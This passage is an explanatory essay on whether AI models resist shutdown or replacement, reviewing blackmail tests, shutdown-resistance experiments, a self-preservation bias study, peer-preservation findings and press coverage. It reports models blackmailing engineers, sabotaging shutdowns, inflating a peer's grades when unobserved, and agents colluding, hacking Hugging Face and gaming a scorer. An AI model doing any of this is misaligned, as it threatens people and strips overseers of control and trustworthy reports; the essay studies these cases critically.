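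Alex Turner, lead author on the 2019 proof, makes a similar distinction. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he sees no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity's existence without being prompted towards some large-scale task, but he worries about people turning models into agents and instructing them to complete large projects.

### Is "goal" the right word?

People who say models have goals usually mean it in a functional sense, where a state counts as a goal if it makes the system select whatever actions lead to a certain outcome, whether or not any feeling is involved. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) uses "goal" in this sense when it applies the instrumental argument to any system that has been given a goal and can act on it. It also notes that resistance in tests differed between companies' models, and takes this as a sign that particular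 training choices are responsible.

The differences suggest that resistance isn't built into every language model. But they don't show that the models that resisted have a self-preservation goal, because training also affects how a model handles conflicting instructions.

Critics of goal language think it treats AI too much like an evolved organism. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* makes this objection to the instrumental argument and says properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must have a survival instinct, but the instrumental argument doesn't rely on one. The agent with the 10-point task got its goal from outside, and blocking the shutdown still scored higher. A condition such as "unless someone tells you to stop" could remove the reason to block it, but developers would have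 to make sure the model had really learned the condition.

Gallow raises a more basic doubt about whether smart technology would have desires at all, though he sets it aside for the sake of argument. Most technology does its job without desires, except in a loose, metaphorical sense. *Existential Indifference* (2026) treats self-preservation as a serious danger in future superintelligent systems but denies that current models work out instrumental goals from final ones.

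That denial is about what models compute, so experiments can test it. Suppose the invoice agent lost its permission to rename files. If it had a functional goal of staying on, we would expect it to try something else, such as copying itself to a different server or asking the operator for more time. If the renaming was just a likely next step in that context, we would have less reason to expect another attempt. Dennett's intentional stance would let us talk about goals wherever this helps us predict what a system will do, but a company deciding which permissions to give the agent needs to know whether it would try again, regardless of what the cause is called.

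## Tests in which models resisted replacement or shutdown

Researchers have put real models in positions similar to that of the invoice agent, which no company ever ran. They write a context with news of a coming shutdown or replacement, give the model some way to act on it, and count what happens over many runs. The best-known rates date from 2025 and describe models that companies have since replaced. They are still useful because researchers repeated the tests with many changes to the context, which gives some evidence of what caused the behaviour.

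### Blackmail in a staged office

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it published a system card, a long document on the models' abilities and risks. One test placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company. The model received emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a newer AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair.

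*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a later study by Anthropic researchers, tested 16 models from several companies. In this scenario, the model had a goal to pursue for the company, could send emails, and could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models when they faced both a threat to themselves and a conflict over their goal.

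The researchers also tested the models with parts of the scenario removed. With no threat and no conflict, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. With the threat alone, many models still resorted to blackmail, even though the emails made clear that the replacement would pursue the same goal. An unfinished goal therefore can't be the whole reason for the blackmail.

Removing the threat of replacement or shutdown from a test gives weak evidence about why the model resisted, because it changes several things at once. It removes any reason for the model to protect itself, but also the obstacle to its work and most of the drama in the scenario.

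In another variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider in its chain of thought whether the situation was a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. Models may therefore behave better when the context looks like a test, which would mean that tests understate the danger. But the runs were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so whatever led the model to write that the situation was real in a particular run may also have made blackmail more likely. A chain of thought also isn't a reliable record of the model's computation.

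Anthropic has reported a blackmail rate of zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. This is weaker evidence than the same result on a new test, because the scenario is famous and later models may have read about it in training, and because Anthropic worked on this behaviour in particular.

### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, designed a simpler test without an affair or office intrigue. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish released the results in 2025 and later published them after peer review. Thorstad considers it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far.

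Thirteen models each had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting the next one after finishing each. Partway through, they received a warning that their next request would shut them down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, interfered with the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

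Those models had been told to solve the problems but had no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added one, resistance fell to 2% of runs for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

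Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why models resisted, and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. They used a stricter standard than Palisade and counted anything other than proceeding straight to the shutdown as a failure. A model that tried to submit its answers early therefore failed, even though it had sabotaged nothing.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
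|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Also, allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |

The explanation of how to comply was needed because the model had sometimes stopped making requests, and its written reasoning treated this as the way to accept the shutdown. The warning about wiping and replacement was a better test of motive, because a model with a strong goal of staying on should have resisted shutdown after reading it. The model complied, and o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the same two sets of clear instructions.

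Rajamanoharan and Nanda then removed the conflict another way, by going back to the unclear instructions but moving the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied with the shutdown every time.

Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that a slightly different test might bring the resistance back, and that the effects of the instructions could be masking a mild preference for staying on.

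Palisade replied that the two groups disagree less than people think. Its researchers had never claimed that the models had a drive to survive, and they too attribute much of the behaviour to something like a drive to finish the task. But they pointed out that the strongest instruction in their own tests had not ended resistance in every model. They also doubted that finding a prompt that stops the resistance proves much, because there are so many possible prompts that someone can find one to remove almost any behaviour. They argued that prompts that produce a behaviour developers have trained against are harder to find, yet they had come across the resistance in about the second set-up they tried.

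Thorstad considers the test weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. It involved a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and when the models were instructed to allow shutdown, most of the resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That interpretation is reasonable for the versions with an instruction, but people who ask an agent to work on a spreadsheet don't usually tell it what to do if someone shuts it down. The version without an instruction is the relevant one for them, and in that version three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time.

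### The same upgrade from two sides

The role-swap test in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* examines advice rather than sabotage. A model compares test scores for an old program and a new one that is slightly better on average, then recommends which to use. It does this twice, once in the role of the old program and once in the role of the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommends the program whose role it is playing both times.

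Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 13.8%. GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20% and its successor, GPT-5.2, had 61%, so newer models didn't reliably have lower rates. A fast version of Grok 4 that answers without written reasoning had the highest rate, at 78%.

The paper compares these figures with 0%, the rate for a perfectly consistent adviser. A model that tossed a coin for every recommendation would score 25%, so a rate of 20% is hard to interpret on its own. Coin-tossing can't explain the high rates, though, because it would lead a model to argue against whichever program it plays as often as for it, and models arguing against their own program was extremely rare.

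Models were most inconsistent when the two programs were almost equally good. When they played the old program, they brought up switching costs and risks that nobody had mentioned, but when they played the new one, they dismissed the same costs and praised the small improvement.

The researchers also asked each model for a recommendation as an outsider with no role. The models often kept the old program when the difference in scores was small, which is sensible if switching has any downside, and chose the new one when the difference was larger. The models with the highest rates departed from these recommendations mainly when they answered as the old program, so their bias came more from refusing replacement than from overselling the new program.

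Researchers added single sentences to the instructions for two versions of Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to see how much the context mattered.

| Added to the instructions | Version that answers directly | Version that reasons in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 33% |
| A competitor will be asked too | 81% | 39% |
| The new program is a further-trained version of the old one | 68% | 17% |
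| This is an evaluation | 79% | 20% |
| Put the company's benefit before your own interests | 48% | 27% |
| Accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

In this study, unlike the blackmail study, the researchers chose which runs included the statement about a test. The statement made no real difference to the version that answers directly. The other version's rate dropped by 13 points, but its rate without any added sentence had a standard deviation of 15 points across repeated runs, so the drop could be due to chance. The instruction to accept replacement had a much larger effect on both versions.

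The paper interprets the remaining 32% as a sign of a robust objective that competes with the instructions. That goes too far, because the same instruction left only 3% in the version that reasons first. The 32% may simply reflect poor instruction-following.

The whole effect may also have a more ordinary explanation. The instructions in this test told the model which side it was on, and it may simply have argued for that side, as a lawyer does for a client. Researchers could check this by casting the model as a salesperson for the old program and then for the new one. If its recommendations changed just as much, self-preservation would not be needed to explain the effect.

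The bias persisted in some cases where an honest adviser should have dropped it. In one scenario, the old program was a known security risk that produced more malicious code, and the new one was equally capable and safer. The version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly still had a rate of 78%. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 55% to 37%.

In another test, the models kept their own names and received published scores for real rivals. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although the Claude model outscored it. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were trying to keep itself in use, it would have had reason to resist both. The result looks more like loyalty to a product line, or treating a successor from the same company as a continuation of itself.

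Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any model, including ones with lower scores. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore come from deferring to any challenger rather than from weighing the evidence well. A company also shouldn't rely on advice from a model that always favors its own replacement, even though that advice is consistent.

### Protecting another model

In 2026, researchers led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that models also interfere when another model is threatened. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter and colleagues, covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several others. The researchers gave the models an ordinary task, such as grading another AI agent's work, and included documents in the context that described their past dealings with that agent and what would happen to it.

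Every model tested interfered in some way on behalf of itself or the other model. Some deliberately gave wrong answers or obstructed a shutdown. In some cases, a model assigned to grade its peer did so accurately when the context suggested that people were watching, but raised the scores when it suggested that they weren't. Song told Fortune (2026) that "the peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all". The study therefore differs from tests that explicitly instruct a model to pursue a goal at any cost. However, the model could read documents about the relationship, and these could have suggested the behaviour.

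Every model kept another model running at least sometimes, but this doesn't show how often each one did it. The finding is hard to explain if models resist shutdown only to finish a task, since keeping the other model running doesn't help with grading its work. Self-preservation doesn't explain it very well either, because the model's own future wasn't in danger.

The researchers offered several explanations, according to another Fortune (2026) article. Models may have learned from human text that people protect those they care about, and even strangers. Models might also have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something "resembling AI solidarity".

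A later replication with several of the same models helps to choose between these explanations. Models again protected their peers, and did so more after a history of good collaboration. When the replication replaced the AI agent facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal, it found no significant difference. This doesn't prove that the two rates are equal, but it fits a reluctance to harm colleagues, learned from text about people, better than solidarity among AIs, which would lead models to treat the two cases differently. Many human graders would also be tempted to go easy on a colleague whose job depended on the result.

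### Changing the model's internal numbers

A self-preservation goal would be easier to establish if researchers could find an internal state that drives resistance and weaken it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* describes a small attempt to change resistance in this way. It uses steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal numbers during a forward pass without changing the weights:

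new vector = h + a × |h| × v

Here h is the vector at one position in a middle layer, |h| is its length, v is the chosen direction, and a sets how far h is moved along v. To find v, the researcher calculated which small changes to h would most increase the score of KEEP, the answer that leaves a process running, relative to the score of STOP. Negative values of a push the answer towards STOP. Separate software checked whether the prompt was about a shutdown, then tried five strengths, up to a fifth of the vector's length, and kept the weakest one that changed the answer.

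The final test had 96 shutdown scenarios, each presented with the answers in both orders. Steering changed the model's answer from KEEP to STOP in 2 of these 192 presentations, and changed no decisions in scenarios unrelated to shutdown. Each change happened with only one order of the answers, which suggests that the model was close to undecided in those cases.

In those two cases and two more from an earlier round, the process facing shutdown was the model itself rather than another program. We would expect this if the direction were related to self-preservation, but four cases are far too few to rely on. The method also guarantees that v affects which answer the model chooses, whether or not the model has a goal behind that choice.

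Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026, also cited in *When AI Says It Feels*) found internal states in a Claude model that correspond to human emotions. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail more often when they strengthened its "desperate" state and less often when they strengthened its "calm" state.

This is better evidence than the model's own account, because the researchers changed the state and saw the behaviour change. It shows that a representation of desperation takes part in the calculation that leads to blackmail, but not that the model feels desperate. It also doesn't settle whether the model has a goal of its own, because a model writing the next scene for a desperate character would need such a representation too.

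### What went wrong in the study of ape language

The strongest criticism of this research comes from people who take the risks seriously. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded the sessions and counted the signs, and the recordings showed trainers unconsciously prompting Nim for the signs they wanted. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. The field lost its funding after Terrace published his results.

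Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", their term for a model secretly pursuing goals people don't want. Much of the evidence consists of striking examples. In one, a researcher suggested that GPT-4 use an online hiring site and did the browsing for it. The model then reportedly pretended to be blind so that a worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Nobody has published the full transcript.

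They also object that many studies lack a proper comparison. Random sampling and odd inputs will produce some bad behaviour in any model, so finding occasional bad behaviour proves little. They complain more specifically that the blackmail scenario, according to the study's own supplementary material, ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it gives little idea of how often the model would do it in a real office.

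Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and then reads that another is better. If it wavers between the two, nobody will call it a threat to humanity. On one interpretation of the shutdown tests, a model that wavers between solving maths problems and shutting down is doing the same thing.

The dessert comparison is useful, but it leaves out that an operator would use the off switch to correct a model's other mistakes. This makes shutdown worth testing, because it matters more than a wrong dessert if a model treats an instruction to allow shutdown as one consideration among several.

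Summerfield and colleagues also dislike the language of these papers, which say that models "understand" that they are scheming or are "willing" to cause harm. They compare a model to an actor. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't revealed a wish to break people's legs, and we can't use the performance to predict how the actor will behave at home.

Some of their criticism is now out of date. When they wrote, none of the main studies they discussed had been peer reviewed, as far as they could tell. The Palisade study has been since. Palisade also varied its instructions widely, Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the conflict, and the role-swap study compared each role with an outsider. Terrace brought these kinds of comparison to the study of apes.

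### Four explanations and the controls

One explanation is that models resist in order to finish their task. It fits the maths problems best, where models resisted a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing and complied with one that came afterwards. It fits the blackmail tests less well, because many models threatened the supervisor even when their replacement would have carried on with the same goal. It does little to explain why some models protect a colleague.

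Some researchers think the maths results confirm the instrumental argument. On this view, a model that complies once the instructions are clear may still be working out that shutdown is bad for its task, but the instruction outweighs that reasoning. Operators would then need a new instruction for every harmful shortcut a capable model might find.

It matters a great deal whether a model takes its goal from the current instructions or carries one from task to task. In the first case, an operator can add a rule that shutdown comes first and expect the model to follow it. The runs with clear instructions support the first, more hopeful reading for the three models tested, but the tasks were short and gave the models little incentive to resist shutdown.

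**Unclear instructions.** This explanation overlaps with the one above, because the instructions conflicted only when a task was unfinished. It accounts for the jump from 7% to 100% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Grok 4's behavior is harder to explain this way. Grok 4 resisted in two thirds of runs even when told to allow the shutdown even if that meant not finishing the task, an instruction that leaves little room for misunderstanding. Either it was bad at ranking instructions or it gave unusual weight to the task, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

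Blackmail doesn't look like a misunderstanding. The context contained no instruction to threaten anyone, and a model would have to disregard a lot of ordinary morality in its training text to infer that the company wanted threats.

The models may be continuing a familiar kind of story. The office scenario, with its secret affair and deadline, reads like a thriller, and a model that has learned to continue thrillers has learned what usually happens next. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, retraining models on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail, which fits this explanation. So does the finding that models protect a human colleague about as readily as an AI.

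Even the maths test may have suggested a role to the model, that of a clever puzzle-solver, and a model that continues the text in that role will look for a way round the obstacle. In a third of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply at once, its written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. The share was 89% among the rarer runs in which it failed to comply after a warning.

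*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) reports that simulated "self-preservation" emerged in an experiment with twelve models under extended prompts. It attributes this to the design of the transformer, which always produces a coherent continuation. This explanation can fit almost any result, because a model that accepts its shutdown also produces a coherent continuation. To explain why a model resists rather than accepts shutdown, we need to know which role the context made likely, and to predict what happens when someone rewrites the context without the dramatic elements.

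A model with a strong learned goal of self-preservation should resist shutdown even when its instructions are clear and even after its task is finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini did not resist in either case. The best evidence for such a goal comes from the blackmail runs in which the replacement shared the model's goals, because the threat to the model was the only problem left. But those runs still included a dramatic story, so we can't tell from them whether the model was pursuing a goal or playing a role.

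Training could make a model resist shutdown without anyone intending it. Ye and colleagues found ordinary-looking training sets that had such side effects, each with only about 150 questions and answers. Many of these sets had similar effects on models of other sizes and from other companies. This shows that such a tendency is easy to create, but not that any released model has one.

A model's stated preferences also don't always match its behaviour. Chua and colleagues trained models on claims of consciousness. These models expressed sadness about shutdown but remained cooperative and helpful in practical tasks.

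On this evidence, an unfinished task and unclear priorities together explain most of the resistance in the maths test, with Grok 4 as a partial exception. Patterns learned from human stories and behaviour better explain the blackmail and the protection of colleagues, but nobody has ruled out a weak general preference for staying in operation. The role-swap results could come from advocacy, such a preference or both.

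### Harm without a motive

A threatening email does a supervisor just as much harm if the model that sent it was only playing a part. In discussing their own result, Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue against a survival drive but still see a real risk of accidents, in which an agent misreads what its user wants and does damage that nobody intended.

The remedy depends on the cause. If unclear instructions are to blame, developers can set a fixed order of priority and test that models follow it. If models learned the habit from stories, that won't help much, and they will need different training. A goal that persists across tasks would be the worst case, because a model might comply whenever it detected that it was being tested.

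Until someone can tell these apart reliably, an operator has to plan for the behaviour itself. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when its instructions put shutdown before everything else. If that rate held in ordinary use, one in every 50 shutdowns would fail, so the operator would need an off switch that the agent's software has no permission to access.

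## How test results become stories of machines that want to survive

A journalist who reduces the 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 to a headline of a dozen words has to leave out nearly everything, including most of what a reader needs to tell whether the model's behavior shows a wish or is a response to a staged situation. Some of the misunderstanding starts earlier, with the words researchers and companies choose when they first describe a result.

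### A chatbot's "fear of being turned off"

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded that the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient. His evidence included a long conversation with it, which he published as *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022). In that conversation, LaMDA generated text describing "a very deep fear of being turned off" and comparing being turned off to death.

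The transcript contains good reasons for doubt. Lemoine and a collaborator joined several chat sessions into one text and edited some of their own prompts, though they marked these edits and did not edit LaMDA's replies. Near the start, Lemoine wrote that he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. Agreement was a very likely continuation. The fear came up when he asked what sorts of things LaMDA was afraid of, which implied that it was afraid of something.

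LaMDA's output also included claims that it meditated every day and enjoyed spending time with friends and family. Anyone who accepts the claim of fear as a report of an inner state needs a reason not to accept the claim about meditation too.

Nitasha Tiku of the *Washington Post* reports in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022) that she asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It replied that it was an "AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot it thought she wanted. She then followed his advice on phrasing, and the conversation flowed. His explanation applies equally well to his own transcript, in which he treated LaMDA like a person and it responded like one.

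Tiku's article included this test, Google's rejection of the claim and several sceptics. Shorter articles had less room for this context. Lemoine had said that if he didn't know LaMDA was a computer program, he would think it was a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. Prater's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022) turned this into the claim that the chatbot "thinks and feels like a human child", although it keeps Lemoine's "if" in the next paragraph.

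*Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (Axios, 2022) and *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (Michigan Public, 2022) both made clear in their headlines that the opinion was the engineer's. Michigan Public's full headline adds that he thinks a chatbot has a soul, which LaMDA's replies do mention. But the headlines left out the leading questions that LaMDA was asked. Without them, readers could only side with the engineer or with his employer, and *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the experts had sided firmly against the engineer.

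### From a staged office to "you"

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported the blackmail and described extreme actions by the final model as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. Anthropic doubted that these actions reflected a tendency "present in ordinary contexts". Belshaw quotes the passage in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*.

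The headline of Shibu's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (2025) continues "If You Try to Shut It Down" and adds the word "Self-Preservation". The line beneath it gives a blackmail rate of 84% for cases where the model had to choose between blackmail and deactivation. That rate comes from a test set at a fictional company, but the headline applies it to the reader.

Both "84%" and "rare" can be true, because they are shares of different things. Suppose that one office task in 100,000 puts a model in a situation like the test, and that the model never blackmails anyone otherwise. (These figures are invented.) The overall rate is then:

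0.84 × 0.00001 = 0.0000084

That is less than one task in 100,000, but it would still mean 84 cases in ten million tasks. Nobody knows how often real work resembles the test, so readers can't use the 84% to predict how a chatbot will behave at the office.

A month later, Fortune (2025) explained the design much better. It called the experiment "highly engineered" and said the researchers had left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and had encouraged it to think about the long-term consequences of its actions. These details make the 84% figure less surprising.

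Other coverage left qualifications out of the headline but included them just below it. In Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025), the test is called fictional only in the summary beneath the headline. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* includes the word "sometimes" in its first sentence but not in its headline. In both cases, people who see only the headline get the stronger claim.

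Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) has the most defensible headline, because a test like this can establish an ability. Shein (2025), in *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, writes of "simulated blackmail behavior" in a fictional scenario. This is careful, but "simulated" could lead readers to underestimate the result. Although the engineer was imaginary, the model did write the threat, and software could have sent it to a real person.

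IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* quotes the Anthropic researcher Aengus Lynch, who wrote that the blackmail problem was "not just Claude", and infers that more capable models are more likely to simulate putting their own survival first. But finding blackmail in several companies' models doesn't show that it increases with ability, and Anthropic has since reported no blackmail in this test from newer, more capable Claude models.

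The phrase "Shutdown Test" in that headline may also lead readers to confuse the Claude Opus 4 test with Palisade's experiment from the same period, which involved maths problems and no blackmail. A headline saying that OpenAI's o3 resists shutdown would be accurate for Palisade's runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, but badly misleading for the runs with one, where resistance almost disappeared. Readers who merge the two experiments may picture o3 threatening an engineer to stay alive, which happened in neither.

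### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 were different because the victim was real. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer count a failure as a success. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of the agents joined. According to METR, the attack "seemed primarily motivated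 by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

The agents' behaviour fits the pursuit of a score much better than an attempt to stay switched on. Some even risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. This doesn't rule out self-preservation, because a failed task is not a shutdown.

Fortune's headline on the reports in August 2026 called the incident a "rogue AI attack". The word "rogue" is fair in one sense, since agents joined in despite noting in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks. But it also suggests a machine that has rejected its makers' control and pursues its own purposes, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test their makers had set. AFP's headline that month, which reported that nearly 700 agents had coordinated the attack, was alarming without suggesting a motive.

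One of the investigators used strong words too, calling the attack an "absolutely wild incident" and a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The summary in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mostly describes what the agents did, such as developing a cheat and trying to tamper with logs. The two descriptions are compatible, because an incident can be a serious warning even if no agent involved had any interest in survival.

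METR's account of the motive also has limits that don't fit in a headline. It draws on the agents' messages and chains of thought, which may leave out what drove their actions. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, though METR describes these agents as often unreliable, and the data did not capture all the activity. METR's statement that agents "expressed great excitement" at finding the message board describes their text, but a reader could easily think it describes a feeling.

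### Human words in research papers

Journalists often take such language from the developers' own reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 uses the phrase "opportunistic blackmail" and describes the model as "more willing than prior models to take initiative". "Takes the initiative more often than prior models" would have reported the same observation without implying that the model has a will.

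To measure how common this is, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, hid the name of the technology in each sentence and had a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

A = ln(probability of a human pronoun / probability of a non-human pronoun)

If "he" or "she" has a combined probability of 0.6 and "it" has 0.2, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means human and non-human pronouns are equally likely. In a random sample of sentences, the average was −3.28, which means non-human pronouns were about 27 times as likely as human ones, so most technical writing treats technology as a thing.

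They applied the measure to about 602,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics, 55,000 in computational linguistics, and 13,719 news headlines (with their opening lines) about papers in the first group. Scores in the abstracts rose between 2007 and 2023, and papers on language models scored especially high. Headlines scored higher than abstracts, even when the researchers considered only papers covered in the news.

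Lin accurately summarises this as a rise in anthropomorphic language in papers, which news coverage amplifies. Cheng and colleagues found no significant rise in headlines, however. Part of the gap between headlines and papers may come from the form, since headlines favour short sentences with active verbs.

The score measures phrasing, not what a writer believes. For example, a sentence stating that large language models "don't actually think" scored high, while a sentence about AI models that can mimic human cognition scored low.

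Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a simpler version, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero. In 158,847 computer science papers, that share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. Ibrahim and Cheng think human comparisons have helped the field and don't want to ban them, but they worry that researchers who rely on them too heavily will overlook explanations and methods that have no human counterpart.

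### News before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles appeared in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Software labelled the role that AI played in each of 49,120 sentences, and two people read samples to check what the labels meant.

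| Measure | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with language about danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Sampled danger sentences with AI as the source (first reader) | 35% | 64% |
| The same, second reader | 31% | 67.5% |
| Sentences with AI as a thinker, speaker or feeler | 190 (3.22%) | 1,011 (2.33%) |

Articles clearly shifted towards danger, but much of the shift came from coverage of people misusing AI in specific ways, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Mentions of vague threats from AI also roughly doubled as a share of the sampled sentences about danger. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most human tasks, stayed at about 1.9%. None of these measures counts stories in which a machine wants to survive.

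Lin cites this study and another as evidence of a shift towards frames of danger and anthropomorphism. The claim about anthropomorphism needs qualifying, because sentences that describe AI as thinking, speaking or feeling became five times as numerous but a smaller share of the total. A person who reads all kinds of news would have seen more of them after the launch, even though they made up a smaller part of what someone reading only about AI would have seen.

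Much of the fall came from sentences about what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age, a cliché that made up more than a fifth of the humanlike sentences before the launch. Without them, the share would have fallen from about 2.5% to about 2.2%. After the launch, more sentences had AI "saying" something, as one would expect once people had a chatbot to quote.

Other studies disagree about the tone of news coverage. Yadlin and Marciano (2024), in *Hallucinating a political future*, studied coverage of ChatGPT from around the world and found a "fear of the machine" running through it. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found mostly cautious reporting in three leading US dailies, which covered everyday uses more than speculative futures. The three studies may all be right about the articles they sampled, since Ryazanov and colleagues excluded paywalled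 newspapers and Yadlin and Marciano chose moments of peak attention.

Vicsek and colleagues also found that coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. So what companies say doesn't always make the news more frightening. A system card full of failures can do that, but an interview about a new product can make coverage more positive.

### "No more and no less"

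During the LaMDA affair, the AI researcher Gary Marcus took the opposite view. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy* quotes him as writing that the systems string words together, "no more and no less", and have no coherent grasp of the world. He compared them to Scrabble players who score points with foreign words they don't understand.

Marcus's sentence was a reasonable reply to Lemoine, because LaMDA was a chatbot and fluent text was the main evidence for its feelings. It would be a poor reply to the events at Hugging Face. The agents there also put together sequences of words, but software ran many of those sequences as commands, and a company suffered a break-in. Marcus was writing about the systems of 2022, but anyone who repeats his sentence today as if it settled what agents can do would be mistaken.

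Lin calls the two errors mirror images. Treating models as parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse, while treating them as near-persons draws debate towards questions such as AI rights. Explaining the blackmail by either a wish to live or next-word prediction also leaves out the details that made the threat a likely output, namely the emails, the affair and the two remaining options, and anyone who wants to prevent another case needs to know about them.

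### Do the stories make people afraid of losing control?

Counting words in articles can't show what readers came to believe, and neither can a poll that measures only how worried people are about losing control of AI. One respondent may imagine a computer that fears death, while another has read about agents that broke into a company to get a better score. Both would tick "very worried", but only the first has attributed a wish to a machine.

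To find a link between fear and beliefs about how models work, researchers have to ask the same people about both. The Searchlight survey did this, and its public dataset could show whether people who picture a model as a database are more or less worried than those who picture it as predicting the next word. The dataset can't identify people who picture a thinking machine, because the survey didn't offer that answer.

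The closest to direct evidence comes from Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, who found a general fear of AI among novices faced with nonsense from ChatGPT. This connects fear with a poor understanding of the system, but the trigger was strange output rather than a news story. The connection may also weaken as incidents become more serious. The investigator who called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot had spent days reading the agents' transcripts, and was more worried afterwards than many people who know far less about how a language model works.
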